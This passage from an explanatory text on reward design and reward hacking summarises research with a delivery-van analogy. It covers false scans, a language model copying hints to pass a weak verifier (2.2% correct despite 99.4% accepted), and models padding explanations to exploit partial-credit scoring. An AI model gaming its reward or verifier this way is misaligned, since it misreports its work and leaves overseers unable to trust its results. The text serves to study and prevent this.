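A shortfall penalty can produce a similar jump. Suppose the van can honestly deliver seven of its ten parcels for a reward of 0.7, or falsely scan all ten for a reward of 1 if nobody notices and zero if it is caught. If the false scans go unnoticed 65% of the time, their expected reward is 0.65, so the agent does better by being honest. For a slightly more capable agent whose false scans go unnoticed 75% of the time, the expected reward is 0.75, so it does better by faking everything. Deliveries fall from seven to zero, and tests on the weaker agent would not have predicted the drop.

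Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake in a proxy, and a shortfall penalty can contain any of them. *Misweighting* means including the right quantities with the wrong weights, as when λ is too low. An *ontological* mistake means using a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as counting scans instead of deliveries. A *scope* mistake means measuring the right quantity over too small an area, such as counting undelivered parcels on only one of the van's streets.

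### Why training first helps and then harms

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation of how this can happen. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

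A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies then form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and for any given reward, the average return rises steadily in one direction across it. Training tends to move in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, this raises both at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and moving along the face may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

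In a simplified example, a van has time for nine deliveries a day. Large parcels are worth 2 points each and small ones 1, but the reward swaps these values. Starting from no deliveries, the fastest way to raise the reward is to add two small parcels for each large one.

| Stage of training | Small parcels | Large parcels | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day is full | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
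| End | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

Until its schedule is full, the van gets better at the real task. After that, it can raise the reward only by swapping large parcels for small ones, which lowers the true value from 12 to 9.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of rewards in small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This was less likely when the two rewards in a pair pointed in similar directions.

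The paper also derives a rule for when to stop training, based on the gain in the proxy reward per unit of change in the policy. This gain drops when the policy's path turns. In the van example, it is about 2.24 until the day is full and 0.71 afterwards. Under the rule, training should stop when the gain falls below a threshold that depends on the largest possible angle between the proxy and true rewards. Here the angle is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34, so training stops at six small parcels and three large ones.

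In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in the true reward. But it assumes the worst about the true reward, so it often stopped too soon, and the average loss ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. The designer also has to know roughly how wrong the proxy could be.

The geometry applies to a shortfall penalty if the state records how much work is missing and the algorithm calculates the penalty before averaging. If the algorithm averages first and then penalizes the shortfall, as P3O does with its limits, the objective has a kink and the proof doesn't cover it.

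Some of the language-model results rose and then fell, as expected, including the stronger judge's scores in the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell so early that any initial improvement must have been brief.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A program that scores a model's answers is often called a *verifier*. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what happens when a verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are correct is then

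p(1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 during training and q rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.35 to 0.30. This share falls whenever the rise in q removes more correct answers than the rise in p adds.

Moya and colleagues identify two forces that can make q grow. Accepted errors earn reward, so the more of them the model already produces, the more strongly training reinforces them. Changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also happen to favour accepted errors, because the answers share features. This second force can instead work against accepted errors, and may be strong enough to reduce q.

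They also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the verifier's record alone. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a world where all the accepted answers are correct and in one where some are wrong, training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. A monitor needs another source of information about correctness, such as reading the answers and spotting mistakes. In the van example, a depot that has only scan records can't tell deliveries from false scans, however many records it keeps.

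To test the theory, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

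The researchers then checked some accepted answers in full and used the results to train the model away from the errors. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. They had first trained the model on examples that included many copied hints, which made hacking more likely, so these results show what can happen under those conditions, not how often it happens in practice.

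### Padding as a way to remove the shortfall

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers that give partial credit. Models had to name which of ten features explained an access-control program's decision to allow or block a request. The researchers could compute exactly which features determined each decision, so they could calculate a true score for every explanation that rewarded naming those features and penalized naming others.

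One of the faulty verifiers scored each explanation by the fraction of a sufficient set of reasons that it named, so it acted as a shortfall penalty on missing reasons and did not penalize extra ones. Another scored how fully the named features determined the decision, and it did not penalize extra features either. A third checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision.

| Training reward | Final score under that reward | True score |
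|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.731 |
| True score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Share of needed reasons named | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the reasons settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Under both partial-credit verifiers, the models padded their explanations. In one case, a model cited eight features when only three determined the result. A shortfall penalty stays the same once the target is met, and if extra reasons aren't penalized, naming every feature is an easy way to meet it. The lack of a penalty above the target is harmless for a delivery van, which can't deliver more parcels than it carries.

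Rewarding only the right decision didn't cause padding, but it taught the model very little. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each verifier before training on pairs of explanations with known true scores. The verifier that checked only decisions favoured the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. This error rate was 20.8% for the verifier that checked whether the reasons settled the decision and 13.2% for the one that counted needed reasons.

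This error rate, the direction of the errors and a short trial run predicted which kind of failure each verifier would produce. They did not reliably predict how much damage the failure would do, which varied between models and training setups. The experiments covered only one kind of task, where an exact true score was available.

### Testing a penalty before training

A designer without an exact true score can still compare a few outcomes by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

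To see how the checks work, suppose a van runs for ten hours a day and can deliver one parcel an hour. It loses 1 point for every parcel still aboard at the end of each hour, and a crash ends the episode.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Delivers all ten parcels | −45 |
| Stays at the depot all day | −100 |
| Crashes after five hours and five deliveries | −35 |
| Dumps all ten parcels in the first hour | 0 |

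The reward should rank outcomes as people would. Here, a crash scores higher than a full day's deliveries because it stops the penalties. If the penalties for the five remaining parcels continue after the crash, the crash scores −60, which is worse than delivering everything but still better than staying at the depot. Making it worse than staying at the depot takes an extra crash penalty of more than 40 points. Knox and colleagues were able to compare a crash halfway through a journey with staying parked under nine published reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

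**Risk.** With an extra crash penalty of 100, a crash scores −160 in total. If the van crashes with probability q and otherwise delivers everything, driving and staying at the depot have the same average score when

45(1 − q) + 160q = 100

The solution is about 0.48, so this reward still favours setting out with a 47% chance of crashing. The extra penalty has to be about 550,000 to make the van stay at the depot whenever the risk is above one in 10,000.

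None of the nine published reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A very large crash penalty could teach an unskilled agent never to drive, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

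If customers only need their parcels by evening, an hourly penalty for undelivered parcels is shaping, which means it guides how the agent does the job but isn't part of the goal. The designer should write down the real goal separately and add any shaping in a form that doesn't change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and found shaping in 13. None of the eight they examined most closely kept it separate from the true reward.

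Designers usually find loopholes by watching a trained agent, but they can also take an honest attempt at the task, add the behaviour they fear and recalculate the score. Dumping the parcels raises the van's score from −45 to 0, so the reward needs to depend on where the parcels end up.

The four warnings apply to the van as follows:

- *Missing outcomes:* the reward takes no account of fuel or damage to other vehicles.
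- *Double counting:* a bonus of 1 per delivery on top of the hourly charge would pay for the same parcel twice.
- *Trial and error:* a rate that the designer has tuned until the van behaves well in one simulated town may fail in another. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.
- *Incomplete description:* charging every half-hour instead of every hour would roughly double the total charge but leave the crash penalty unchanged, so a published reward means little without the length of a step and the rules for ending an episode.

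Similar comparisons can distinguish most of the failures in the first table. If adding a back-and-forth detour raises an attempt's score, the agent can collect reward for the same progress twice. If an answer without its essential part scores higher than one that has it but lacks several minor parts, the reward allows minor parts to compensate for a missing essential one.

None of these tests detects stalling at a wall, because reaching the goal still gives the best score. To find the problem, the designer has to calculate the score at each point along the intended route and look for stretches where real progress lowers the score.
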